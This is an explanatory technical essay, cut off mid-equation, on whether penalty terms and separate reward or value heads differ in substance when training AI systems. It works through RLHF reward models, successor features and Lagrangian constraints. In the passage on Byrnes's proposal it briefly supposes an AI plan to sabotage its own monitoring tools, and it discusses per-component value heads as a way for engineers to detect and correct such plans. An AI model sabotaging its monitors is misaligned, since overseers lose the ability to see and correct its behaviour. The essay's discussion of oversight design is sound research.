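# Whether penalty terms and architecturally separate objectives differ in substance when training AI systems

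## Two ways to train one system for several things

Developers usually train an AI system for several things at once. A chat assistant should answer questions well and decline to help with a robbery. An online shop's search model has to match queries to both products and adverts. Researchers call each of these aims an objective, meaning a quantity that training pushes up or down. A developer with more than one objective can add them into a single number, with a penalty for whatever the system should avoid, and train on that number. Alternatively, the developer can give each objective its own output, estimate of future reward, set of parameters or entire network.

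The two approaches may not produce different systems, even though they look nothing alike on a diagram. The separate parts usually have to be combined before the system can act, and often they are simply added together. Whether separation achieves anything that a penalty could not depends on which part the developer separates and how the separate numbers are used afterwards.

### An assistant that should help and avoid harm

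The standard example is an assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected a separate set of human judgements for each quality. For helpfulness, crowdworkers gave a language model ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two replies at each step. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of the two replies. The aims conflict, because an assistant that avoids harm by refusing every request is useless, while one that complies with every request will eventually help someone plan a crime such as a bank robbery. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the case of a user who asks how to become a serial killer: the fuller, better organised reply is more helpful, but the refusal is more harmless.

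To train such an assistant, the developer needs a loss, which is a number that is high when the system does badly. Let L_help be high when replies are unhelpful and L_harm be high when they are harmful. The penalty design adds them:

L = L_help + c·L_harm

The second part is the penalty term, and its coefficient c sets how much a unit of harm counts against a unit of helpfulness. If c stays constant during training, the formula is a fixed weighted sum. With c = 2, a version of the assistant with L_help = 0.7 and L_harm = 0.2 has a total loss of 1.1. A version with losses of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same total, so the two are equally good under the training objective.

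An optimiser then lowers the loss by changing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter rose slightly. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Suppose raising one parameter would lower the helpfulness loss at a rate of 3 and raise the harm loss at a rate of 1. The two objectives conflict here, and the coefficient c determines whether the optimiser raises or lowers the parameter. With c = 2, raising it would reduce the total loss at a rate of 1, so the optimiser raises it. With c = 4, raising it would increase the total loss at a rate of 1, so the optimiser lowers it.

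In the separate-heads design, all tasks share one part of the network, called the trunk, and each task has its own small output part, called a head. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes this layout as a common template in computer vision, where the trunk is a feature extractor. In language processing, it is also called hard sharing or multi-head architecture, according to *Multi-Task Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2021). For the assistant, the trunk reads a request together with a candidate reply, a helpfulness head outputs one score, and a harm head outputs another. Each head has its own loss, which is low when its score agrees with human judgement.

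Heads do not by themselves remove the sum. *Multi-task Self-Supervised Visual Learning* (2017) describes a network with a trunk of 88 convolutional layers and a head for each task. Only one head is active at any training step, but the optimiser averages gradients over many steps, so the overall loss is still a sum of the task losses. Write θ for the trunk's parameters and φ_help and φ_harm for those of the heads. If the total loss is again L_help + c·L_harm, the gradients are:

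- for the trunk θ: the gradient of L_help plus c times the gradient of L_harm
- for φ_help: the gradient of L_help alone
- for φ_harm: c times the gradient of L_harm alone

Each head, helpfulness and harm, is now trained only on its own loss. The trunk, which holds nearly all the parameters, is still trained on a weighted sum of the two losses.

The two designs also use the same symbol, L_harm, for different things. In the penalty design, L_harm is low when the assistant writes harmless replies, whereas in the separate-heads design it is low when the harm head judges replies correctly. A harm head could therefore judge every reply correctly while the assistant goes on producing dangerous instructions. The head's score affects behaviour only if it is used to choose between replies or as a training signal.

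### From scores to behaviour

For language models, that step usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earned a high reward. The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. In a language model, the policy is the probability distribution over the next token (a word or fragment of a word), which the network produces through a dedicated language-modelling head.

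The rewards come from a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's replies. Lambert (2025) describes the usual way to build one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer takes a language model, attaches a small linear head that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural zero, which matters when a developer wants to set a limit on harm.

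A reward model scores a whole reply. A value function is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given point, such as halfway through a sentence. The advantage of a reply is its score minus a baseline, which may be the value estimate or the average score of a group of replies to the same request. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the last has an advantage of +0.3, so the update makes it more likely. The first has an advantage of −0.3 and becomes less likely.

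Developers also use penalties here, but they subtract them from a reward instead of adding them to a loss. In the most common version, which Lambert describes, training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that point.

A developer who has two scores for an assistant's reply but needs one reward must choose a combination rule, the function that turns several scores into one decision or training signal. A weighted sum is one option. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, to give the reward r = h·s. Suppose a dangerous but useful reply has h = 0.9 and s = 0, and a polite refusal has h = 0.3 and s = 1. The product gives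 0 and 0.3, so the refusal scores higher. The weighted sum h + 0.5·s gives 0.9 and 0.8, so the dangerous reply scores higher. A larger weight on safety would reverse that result, but when s = 0 the sum still equals h at any weight, while the product is 0.

Another option is a constraint, which sets a level that the system must meet, such as an average harm score below some threshold. Training can enforce it with a multiplier, a penalty coefficient that rises while the system violates the constraint and falls while the system meets it with a margin. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that this is close to an ordinary penalty, because if the multiplier's step size is zero, the coefficient stays constant and the method is a fixed weighted sum. They recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences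 better.

### Where the objectives can stay apart

A developer can separate objectives in the reward model, the value function or the policy while leaving them merged in the other two.

| Place | Merged | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | One prediction of total future reward | One prediction for future helpfulness and another for future harm |
| Combination rule | Scores merge early, in a fixed sum | Scores stay apart until a minimum, product, threshold or constraint joins them |
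| Internal state | The agent tracks one running total | The agent tracks a variable for each need, such as food and water |
| Gradient | The optimiser computes one gradient of the total loss | The optimiser computes one per objective and may alter them before adding |
| Representation | All objectives use the same internal features | Each objective has some features of its own |
| Reward model | One score per reply | A head or a network for each quality |
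| Advantage | The total score against its average | Each score against its own average, with the sum taken afterwards |
| Parameters | Every objective can change every parameter | Each objective can change only some of them |
| Outputs | Every objective applies to the whole output | Each objective applies to chosen parts of the output |

Separation comes in degrees even within a single row. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They were not fully independent, because both started from checkpoints of the pretrained chat model and each trained partly on data gathered for the other quality. The safety model's training mixture was 90 per cent safety data and 10 per cent helpfulness data.

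It also matters whether the separate part remains in the system after training. The reward models in *Llama 2* and *Safe RLHF* are separate from the assistant. They produce the training signal, but the trained assistant is one network with one policy. If the developer deploys it alone, the deployed system has no separate part that scores harm.

### Four questions that experiments can settle

"Differ in substance" can mean several things, and two designs may differ in one sense but be identical in another.

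1. Do the two designs have the same best solution? This is a mathematical question about an ideal optimiser with unlimited time. It turns on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Fixed weighted sums cannot reach every point on some fronts, so a different combination rule may have a different optimum. A different layout of heads under the same rule may not.

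2. Does training reach that solution by the same path? Real training stops after a finite number of small steps. Two designs with the same optimum can end up in different places if their gradients differ along the way. To test this, a researcher starts both from the same parameters, gives them the same data and the same number of steps, and compares the losses as training proceeds.

3. Do the trained systems behave alike on new inputs? Two assistants with equal training losses may still respond differently to a request that disguises its purpose in a way the training data never covered. Here the researcher has to match the systems on familiar inputs first and compare them on unfamiliar ones afterwards.

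4. Can people inspect or adjust the trained system differently? An engineer may want to know whether a plan scored well because it helps the user or because the harm estimate was too low. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, a blog post from 2021, proposes separate value predictions for this purpose, and also so that an engineer who regrets one component of the reward can drop it from the value calculation at once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes up adjustment from another side, with a method that leaves the language model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

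A change that only made the system easier to inspect would still be a real difference, but a different one from making the assistant safer. Being able to read the harm score doesn't establish that the assistant does less harm without answers to the first three questions.

### The confound

Many comparisons between the designs change several things at once. *Safe RLHF*, which carries out the running example in full, is a good case. Conventional training would use one preference label per pair of replies and one reward model. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness independently and also mark each reply as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They trained two networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and combined the two scores with an adaptive multiplier λ, minimising −(expected reward) + λ·(expected cost). They note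 that this amounts to adding a penalty term to the helpfulness objective. If the resulting assistant is better than a conventional one, the improvement could come from the labels, the second network or the adaptive multiplier.

The constraint required changes to both the data and the cost model's loss. A constraint needs a zero point, so that "cost below zero" means "safe", and preference pairs alone do not supply one. Dai and colleagues therefore added a classification term to the loss that pushes the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. They needed the extra safety labels to train with this term.

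Researchers can still vary the architecture and the rule for combining objectives one at a time. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) varies the architecture and keeps the rule the same. Its loss is a weighted sum over six tasks, and its designs range from fully shared parameters, with a text prefix to identify the task, through separate classification heads to private layers. The weights follow from the amount of data per task, which ranges from 14,000 to 404,000 examples, rather than from anyone's choice. The opposite comparison keeps the network the same and replaces a fixed coefficient with a multiplier, as Ramirez and colleagues propose.

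A change that seems purely architectural can also add training data. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes a recommendation model with one head that predicts clicks and another that predicts a later event only for items that users clicked. Adding a head that predicts the later event for all items lets the model learn from cases where the event happened without a click. Increasing an existing weight could not do this, because the conditional head never trains on those cases. The added head is useful here because it brings in those examples, so a fair comparison would be with a penalty design that received the same examples.

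Computation also tends to grow with the number of parts. In Lambert's account, the most elaborate of the common algorithms already needs four models: the policy, a frozen copy of it, a reward model and a value function. A separate harm model would be a fifth. The 2021 blog post offers a guess that extra value outputs would add a few per cent to the computation, while separate policies would multiply it several times over. A system with two policies should therefore be compared with a single policy that had the same computing budget, including the training runs used to choose c.

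Yuan and colleagues compare two production models, o3 and GPT-5, which differ in architecture, data and general ability. They also run a cleaner comparison between two models that have the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differ only in the safety-training method. One model gets refusal training. The other gets a new method that uses new example answers in the supervised stage and the product h·s in the reinforcement learning stage. This comparison can test the whole method against refusal training, but it can't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. That test would need a third model, trained with the same example answers and on a weighted sum of the same two scores.

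## When separate value heads leave behaviour unchanged, and what they still add

The two designs are easiest to compare in the value function, where we can answer part of the question with algebra alone. Suppose a developer replaces one estimate of total future reward with two, one for helpfulness and one for harm, and the system chooses actions using their sum with fixed weights. If both estimates are exact and describe the same policy, the choices stay the same. Separate heads can still change how well a network learns, and an engineer can read and adjust them individually.

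### Why the sums agree

Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its size. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the discounted total that a system can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows policy π from then on. Let the reward be a weighted sum of components, r = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. Then

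Q^π(s, a) = E[Σ_t γ^t Σ_k w_k r_{k,t}] = Σ_k w_k E[Σ_t γ^t r_{k,t}] = Σ_k w_k Q_k^π(s, a)

where E is the average over possible futures and Q_k^π is the value of component k alone. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the weights can move outside. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, write out these steps for a policy that acts at random, but they hold for any policy that is the same for every component.

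In the assistant example, the reward is helpfulness minus 2 times harm, and γ = 0.9. The assistant writes a reply in two steps and can open in a detailed or a brief style. The figures for step 2 are averages over what the current policy would write next.

| | Detailed opening | Brief opening |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness at steps 1 and 2 | 0.4, 1.0 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| Harm at steps 1 and 2 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.1 |
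| Value of helpfulness | 0.4 + 0.9·1.0 = 1.30 | 0.3 + 0.9·0.5 = 0.75 |
| Value of harm | 0.1 + 0.9·0.4 = 0.46 | 0.0 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.09 |
| Separate values, then summed | 1.30 − 2·0.46 = 0.38 | 0.75 − 2·0.09 = 0.57 |
| Merged reward at steps 1 and 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Value of the merged reward | 0.2 + 0.9·0.2 = 0.38 | 0.3 + 0.9·0.3 = 0.57 |

Both routes give 0.38 and 0.57, so both favour the brief opening.

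The components must also share a discount factor, as Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) note in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*. If a developer gave harm a longer horizon than helpfulness, no single discounted reward with fixed weights would reproduce the resulting objective. Replacing the sum with a minimum or a threshold would also break the identity, because the average of a minimum generally differs from the minimum of the averages.

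### Exact in a table, approximate in a network

In a small enough problem, a system can store its values in a table with one entry for each pair of situation and action. After every step, the learning rule moves an entry a fraction α of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next situation and action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

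This rule is linear, so if the separate tables initially add up to the merged table, and all the tables use the same α, experience and next action a′, the separate tables still add up to the merged one after every update. The two designs then agree throughout training as well as at the end.

A network fits all its predictions with shared parameters, rather than a separate entry for each situation, and it is trained to reduce squared errors. The squared error of a total can't be found by adding up the squared errors of its components. Suppose the helpfulness estimate is 0.2 too high and the harm estimate is 0.1 too high. The total, helpfulness minus twice harm, is exactly right, so training on the total changes nothing. Training on the separate heads still has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.01 to reduce, so it keeps adjusting both the heads and the trunk. If the network could represent every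 value perfectly, both methods would have the same best answer. With limited capacity and training, they usually reach different approximations, and those from separate heads aren't necessarily better, because the trunk could use up capacity predicting two components that always cancel.

Van Seijen and colleagues tested this with a nearly ideal comparison. An agent earned a reward of 1 for each of five fruits it collected on a 10 × 10 grid, where the fruits were placed at random among ten possible locations. The network had 110 inputs, a hidden layer of 250 units, ten heads that each output a value for each of four actions, and a final layer that combined the heads with fixed weights. The baseline, a deep Q-network (DQN), trained this network on the error in the combined value. The Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) trained the same network on the error of each head, with one head for each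 possible fruit location, and learned clearly better.

"Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning" tested two training targets for each method, the value of acting optimally and the value of acting at random. For the random policy, the identity guarantees that both methods have the same ideal summed values at a given discount factor. DQN did best with the optimal target and HRA with the random one. Since HRA's best result beat DQN's best, it also beat DQN trained on the random target, so the advantage came from learning and not from a different ideal answer. However, the experimenters tuned the discount factor separately for each method, and HRA received more information because it was told which location each reward came from.

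A further test in the same domain changed the architecture so that each head received only the agent's position and whether that head's location held a fruit. With this network, HRA improved but DQN got worse, so the narrower heads helped only when each had its own training target.

### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes's 2021 post, *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, applies the identity to the control of very capable AI systems. In his proposal, the developer sends the system a vector of rewards instead of their total. The system learns one value for each component and adds the values when it compares thoughts, actions or plans. Policy learning still uses the sum of the prediction errors (the gaps between expected and received reward) to make actions more or less likely. Byrnes says that up to this point there is "no input-output difference whatsoever". That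 is true of the exact values, though a trained network may differ for the reasons above. Byrnes suspects that splitting up unrelated rewards would make the values easier to fit.

He gives inspection and control as reasons to use separate value heads even when they leave behaviour unchanged. From a single high value, you can't tell whether a plan is to sabotage the system's monitoring tools or to think more efficiently. A vector of values could show that the high value comes from, say, the reward for following yesterday's command, even if the plan leads to that reward indirectly.

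The heads provide this only if each trains on its own reward. The DQN baseline in the fruit experiment also had ten heads, but its loss depended only on their combined value. One head could be 5 too high and another 5 too low without changing the loss, so the individual numbers needn't mean anything. Even a well-trained head predicts only the expected amount of its reward. If a harm head has learned to predict the scores of a faulty harm detector, it will give a low number to a harmful plan that the detector wrongly scores as low-harm.

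Separate value heads let the developer change the agent's values immediately by lowering a component's weight in the sum or dropping it. Byrnes compares the need for this immediate control to a car's steering wheel, which has to turn the wheels at once. With a single value function, the developer would have to change the reward and wait for the values to be relearned. Byrnes illustrates the delay with a person who suddenly stops enjoying the respect of people they admire. They might give up telling jokes fairly soon but go on watching football for months before the habit fades, because its only purpose was to help them fit in. In the simplest form of value learning, a correction moves back about one step each time the agent repeats the task, so values many steps before the reward stay wrong for many repetitions.

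Changing the weights changes the values at once, but not the policy. In the example above, cutting the weight on harm from 2 to 1 raises the value of the detailed opening to 1.30 − 0.46 = 0.84 and that of the brief one to 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66. A system that always takes the action with the highest value would switch to the detailed opening immediately. A system with a separate policy that had learned to open briefly 95 per cent of the time would continue to do so until further training changed it. If the developer deployed only the policy, as with a language model that samples its next token, editing the value weights would have no effect.

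Byrnes accepts that the policy lags but thinks this is tolerable. Old habits would still come to mind, and the system might sometimes act on one without thinking, but once it considered the action, the edited values would make it unattractive. He expects dangerous behaviour to come from new and clever plans, and he expects a system to consult its values while making them.

This argument works better for rejecting plans than for getting the system to start doing something, because the values only rank options that the policy proposes. If the policy has already learned to suggest ten risky replies, raising the weight on harm can only shift the choice to the least risky of the ten. The control that Byrnes describes therefore depends on how much of the system's behaviour is selected by comparing values, and on how varied the proposed options are.

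A reader of the post objected that a system wouldn't need the extra heads if it predicted the consequences of each plan and scored them with the current reward, since it would respond to a changed reward at once. Byrnes didn't fully agree, because "model-based", the usual term for such systems, covers many different designs.

### Successor features

Other readers pointed Byrnes to a method that already made this kind of reweighting precise. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. Here φ is a list of measurable things about a step, such as how much help and harm it contained, and w is the list of weights. They define the successor features ψ^π(s, a) as the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows policy π. The value is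 then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w

For the detailed opening, ψ = (1.30, 0.46). With w = (1, −2) the value is 0.38, and with w = (1, −1) it is 0.84. The agent learns ψ with the usual rule for values, with the features in place of the reward:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))]

The weights don't appear in this equation, so ψ doesn't have to be relearned when they change. If the features are the reward components, successor features are the same thing as the separate value heads.

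However, ψ^π still depends on the old policy π. After the weights change, ψ^π·w gives the right value for continuing with that policy, which may be a poor one for the new weights. In the example, the 0.4 for harm at step 2 applies to an assistant that keeps writing as it did before. If the values are exact, an agent that takes the highest-valued action at every step will do at least as well as the old policy, but it may fall short of the best policy for the new weights.

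Barreto and colleagues reduce this gap by storing successor features for several policies, each learned under different weights. When given new weights, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this generalised policy improvement and prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent can draw on different policies in different situations.

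They also limit how far the result can fall short of the optimum for the new weights. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · d + ε)

where φ_max is the largest size of the feature vector, d is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights for which the agent has a stored policy, and ε is the largest error in the values. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no error, moving the weights by 0.05 costs at most 1. Moving them from (1, −2) to (1, −1) costs at most 20, which is hardly a guarantee, since the best and worst possible totals under the new weights differ by no more than about 28.

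In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms to a goal, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. An agent using successor features earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies without them, and that second agent earned roughly twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the 8 it had never trained on.

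The method requires tasks to share an environment and differ only in reward weights, an assumption that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates in its account of this literature. A developer can fit any single reward into the formula by making it a feature, but a future reward fits only if it is a combination of features that the agent has already tracked. For example, if none of those features measures privacy, no choice of weights will make the values reflect it.

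Features that are easier to inspect can perform worse. In the four-room experiment, agents that learned their own features seemed to reach good performance faster than an agent with features that matched the rewards exactly. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features gave a signal in more situations. But a learned feature doesn't come with a name such as "harm", so an engineer may not know which weight to change.

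*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) deals with the lagging policy more directly. It builds both the value function and the policy from K components and scales both with the same list of numbers, so changing a number changes the value and the policy's action together. A small layer computes these numbers from the agent's goal. The design doesn't provide a way to turn each named reward on or off, because the components are learned rather than assigned to particular rewards.

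### When each head has its own best next action

The identity fails when the heads describe different policies. Q-learning, a common learning rule, makes this an easy mistake. It trains each value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If each head applies the rule to its own values, the best next action can differ between heads.

Suppose a robot can enter a junction where going left earns 1 on reward A only and going right earns 1 on reward B only. Ignore discounting. Head A gives the junction a value of 1, because the best action for A is to go left. Head B also gives it 1, because the best action for B is to go right. The heads add up to 2, but the robot can go only one way and will earn 1. If another route offered a total of 1.5, the robot should take it, yet the summed values would send it to the junction. In general, for positive weights,

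Σ_k w_k max_a Q_k(s, a) ≥ max_a Σ_k w_k Q_k(s, a)

and the two sides are equal only when some single action is best for every head.

For an assistant, the mistake would make risky openings look safe. Halfway through a dangerous reply, the most helpful continuation is to finish the instructions, and the least harmful is to stop and refuse. A helpfulness head would score the opening as if the assistant were going to finish, and a harm head as if it were going to refuse, so the sum would credit the opening with both the full help and the lack of harm.

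Laroche and colleagues show that the error can stop an agent from acting at all. In their simplest case, an agent can complete a task worth r₁, complete another worth r₂, or wait. Completing either task ends the episode. Summing the heads gives waiting a value of γr₁ + γr₂, because each head's estimate assumes that its own task comes next. With both rewards at 1 and γ = 0.9, waiting scores 1.8 and either task scores 1, so the agent waits forever. Adding randomness to its choices doesn't fix this, because the options aren't tied. A fruit-collecting agent can get stuck in the same way between three fruits whenever γ is above 0.5. It walks into a wall because every useful move takes it further from two of them.

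A lower discount factor can prevent this. Laroche and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic task where every move can be undone and no reward is negative, the agent can't get stuck if γ is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of actions. With four actions, this bound is 1/3, and a reward three steps away then counts for less than 4 per cent of its size.

A better remedy is to give every head the same next action. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide an agent into subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. The subagents send their values for every action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. With the heads and the sum unchanged, the result depends on which next action the learning rule uses. If each subagent uses Q-learning, which updates towards the value of the next action that subagent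 rates highest, the whole agent behaves suboptimally. If each uses Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the whole agent actually takes next, the agent reaches the globally optimal policy.

The correction also works with Q-learning. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares the two update rules. In HRA, each head takes the maximum over its own values, whereas in the alternative, RD², every head uses the action with the highest summed value. When the values are stored in a table, RD² reproduces ordinary Q-learning on the total reward.

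Laroche and colleagues compared the possibilities in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. Each fruit gives a reward of 1, and each contact with a ghost gives a reward of -10.

- Heads that each followed their own best action got stuck at high discount factors. At low ones they scored well but became unstable once the experimenters added noise.
- Heads that valued random behaviour obeyed the identity and never got stuck, but the agent collected fruit poorly near ghosts, since an agent moving at random there would often run into one.
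- Heads that valued the combined agent's own choices scored well and tolerated noise. This method is sure to reach the optimum only if every head sees the full state of the game, which removes one of the attractions of splitting the problem up.

### Scores from separate critics

HRA's best-known result is in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Van Seijen and colleagues gave each pellet, fruit and ghost its own value and compared the agent with A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the total score. "Fixed start" means every game began the same way, and "random start" means games began at points taken from a human's play.

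| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million. The object positions don't explain the difference in scores, because A3C scored almost as low with them as it did with raw pixels.

Much else differed, however. HRA learned close to 1,800 predictors, each for reaching one place on one map, and stored them in tables rather than a neural network. The designers specified which inputs mattered for each predictor and when its task was over, and they added heads that encouraged exploration. They also changed how the heads' outputs were combined. With a plain sum, the agent's score climbed to about 10,000 and then fell, because the ghost penalty outweighed the value of the pellets when only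 a few remained. The designers rescaled the point-scoring heads to lie between 0 and 1 and cut the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10. The final score therefore reflects all these choices together, although even the plain sum did far better than A3C during training.

The predictors estimated the value of moving at random, so for pellets, which don't move, a single accurate value function for the same random policy would have given much the same totals. But that function could not have been learned in a table. Splitting the reward made learning feasible because, by van Seijen and colleagues' estimate, each predictor had only about 10^3 possible inputs, compared with about 10^77 for the whole game.

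Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, with the help of a value function, called the critic. In *Multi-Critic Actor Learning*, Mysore, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained one actor to perform in several distinct styles and gave each style its own critic. A shared critic has to learn to tell the styles apart, and its estimates for one style can interfere with its estimates for another. The paper reports gains of up to 56 per cent over single-critic baselines, and success on some styles that single-critic methods may fail to learn. In a test version of a UFC fighting game, the trained characters moved smoothly between fighting styles. However, the styles were separate tasks rather than parts of one reward earned simultaneously, so this is evidence about interference between tasks more than about separating a penalty from a reward.

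Recent work on robots is closer to the penalty question. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) uses three value heads, for task performance, exploration and restrained movement, and adds their advantages with fixed weights. An advantage is a sum of rewards and value estimates, so the identity applies here too. If the three heads were exact, the policy would receive the same signal as from one exact critic trained on the weighted reward, so any benefit from separate heads has to come from more accurate estimates.

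*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) looks for that benefit with noisy real-world observations. Its critic has a shared trunk and separate heads for completing the task and for grasping, which guide separate policies for the arm and gripper. According to the paper, splitting should help when each reward depends on a small set of variables that barely overlaps with the others. Helpfulness and harm in a conversation may not meet that condition, since both can depend on every word of the request.

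*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains an agent to reach a sequence of goals. One small network estimates the return from a single goal, and the critic adds up its outputs over the sequence. The sum is exact because the rewards add and the agent can reach each goal independently. This design adds flexibility, since the same network handles a sequence of any length.

Other multi-critic designs change the combination rule along with the architecture. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for locomotion, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts, and normalises each critic's advantages before adding them. If one set of advantages typically varied by 10 and another by 0.1, normalising would multiply the relative influence of the smaller set by 100. A single critic with different reward weights might have the same effect. *Automated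 Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) computes a policy gradient for each component before summing, but it also uses rules that change the weights during training.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, avoid the normalising problem by scaling all the advantages together, which preserves their ratios. They give every reward term its own value head and add a rule that alters conflicting policy gradients. Across 13 simulated robot tasks, their method beat a standard single-critic algorithm by an average of 4.6 per cent on a symmetric measure of percentage change. The gains were larger in tasks with more conflict, with a rank correlation of 0.736. On a quadcopter task with little conflict, the two methods performed about equally, even though the separate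 heads were still in place. This suggests that most of the improvement came from how the method combined the gradients, although testing this directly would require a version with the heads but without the rule.

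## What a fixed weighted sum cannot reach

Separate value heads that feed a fixed sum lead to the same ideal behaviour as a single head. To change that behaviour, the developer has to change the rule that combines the scores. Other rules can reach some trade-offs that no fixed weights can, however long training lasts.

### A problem that no coefficient solves

Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem that has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. For the assistant, x could be the amount of detail in its answer to a risky request, with cos x as the helpfulness loss and sin x as the harm. More detail makes the answer more helpful and more harmful, so the best choice is the largest x that the limit allows, x* = arcsin ε. If ε = 0.5, x* is 0.524 and the helpfulness loss is 0.866.

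The penalty version of the problem minimises cos x + c·sin x, where c is fixed. The second derivative of this total is −cos x − c·sin x, which is negative across the range. The graph is therefore a dome, and its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves these cases:

- If c is below 1, the optimiser chooses x = π/2. Harm is 1, twice the limit.
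- If c is above 1, it chooses x = 0. Harm is zero, but the helpfulness loss is as high as it can be.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No coefficient gives x*. The slopes of the two terms cancel at x* when c equals λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.577 when ε = 0.5. But the total at x* is then 0.866 + 0.577·0.5 = 1.155, which is its maximum, so an optimiser minimising the total would move away from x* even if it started right beside it.

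The reason is easier to see on a graph of helpfulness loss against harm. As x varies, the outcomes trace a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin. Outcomes with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line, and minimising the total means moving that line towards the origin for as long as it touches the curve. The last point it touches is always at one end of the curve. If the curve bulged towards the origin instead, different weights would pick out different points along it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that when the loss and the limited quantity are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the parameters, and a suitable multiplier exists, the constrained optimum also minimises a weighted sum with that multiplier as its coefficient. Neural networks rarely meet the convexity condition, and a developer can't easily check the shape of the curve near the limit without first solving the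 constrained problem.

### A coefficient that responds to violations

The Lagrangian method replaces c with a multiplier λ, which changes during training. Let f be the loss, g the quantity under the limit, and η and α two step sizes. Training alternates between two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g(x) − ε))

x ← x − α(∇f(x) + λ∇g(x))

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. The first update adjusts the multiplier, and the second is an ordinary penalty step with λ as the coefficient.

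This plain form of the method, called gradient descent-ascent, also fails on the cosine problem. Ramirez and colleagues report that x either oscillates around the right answer or stops at one end of the range. For any given λ the graph is still a dome, so each step in x tends to move away from x*, and the multiplier changes too late to correct this.

They solve the problem by damping the multiplier. Write v_t for the violation g(x_t) − ε at step t. The damped update, a form of what engineers call PI control, is

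λ ← max(0, λ + ηv_t + ω(v_t − v_{t−1}))

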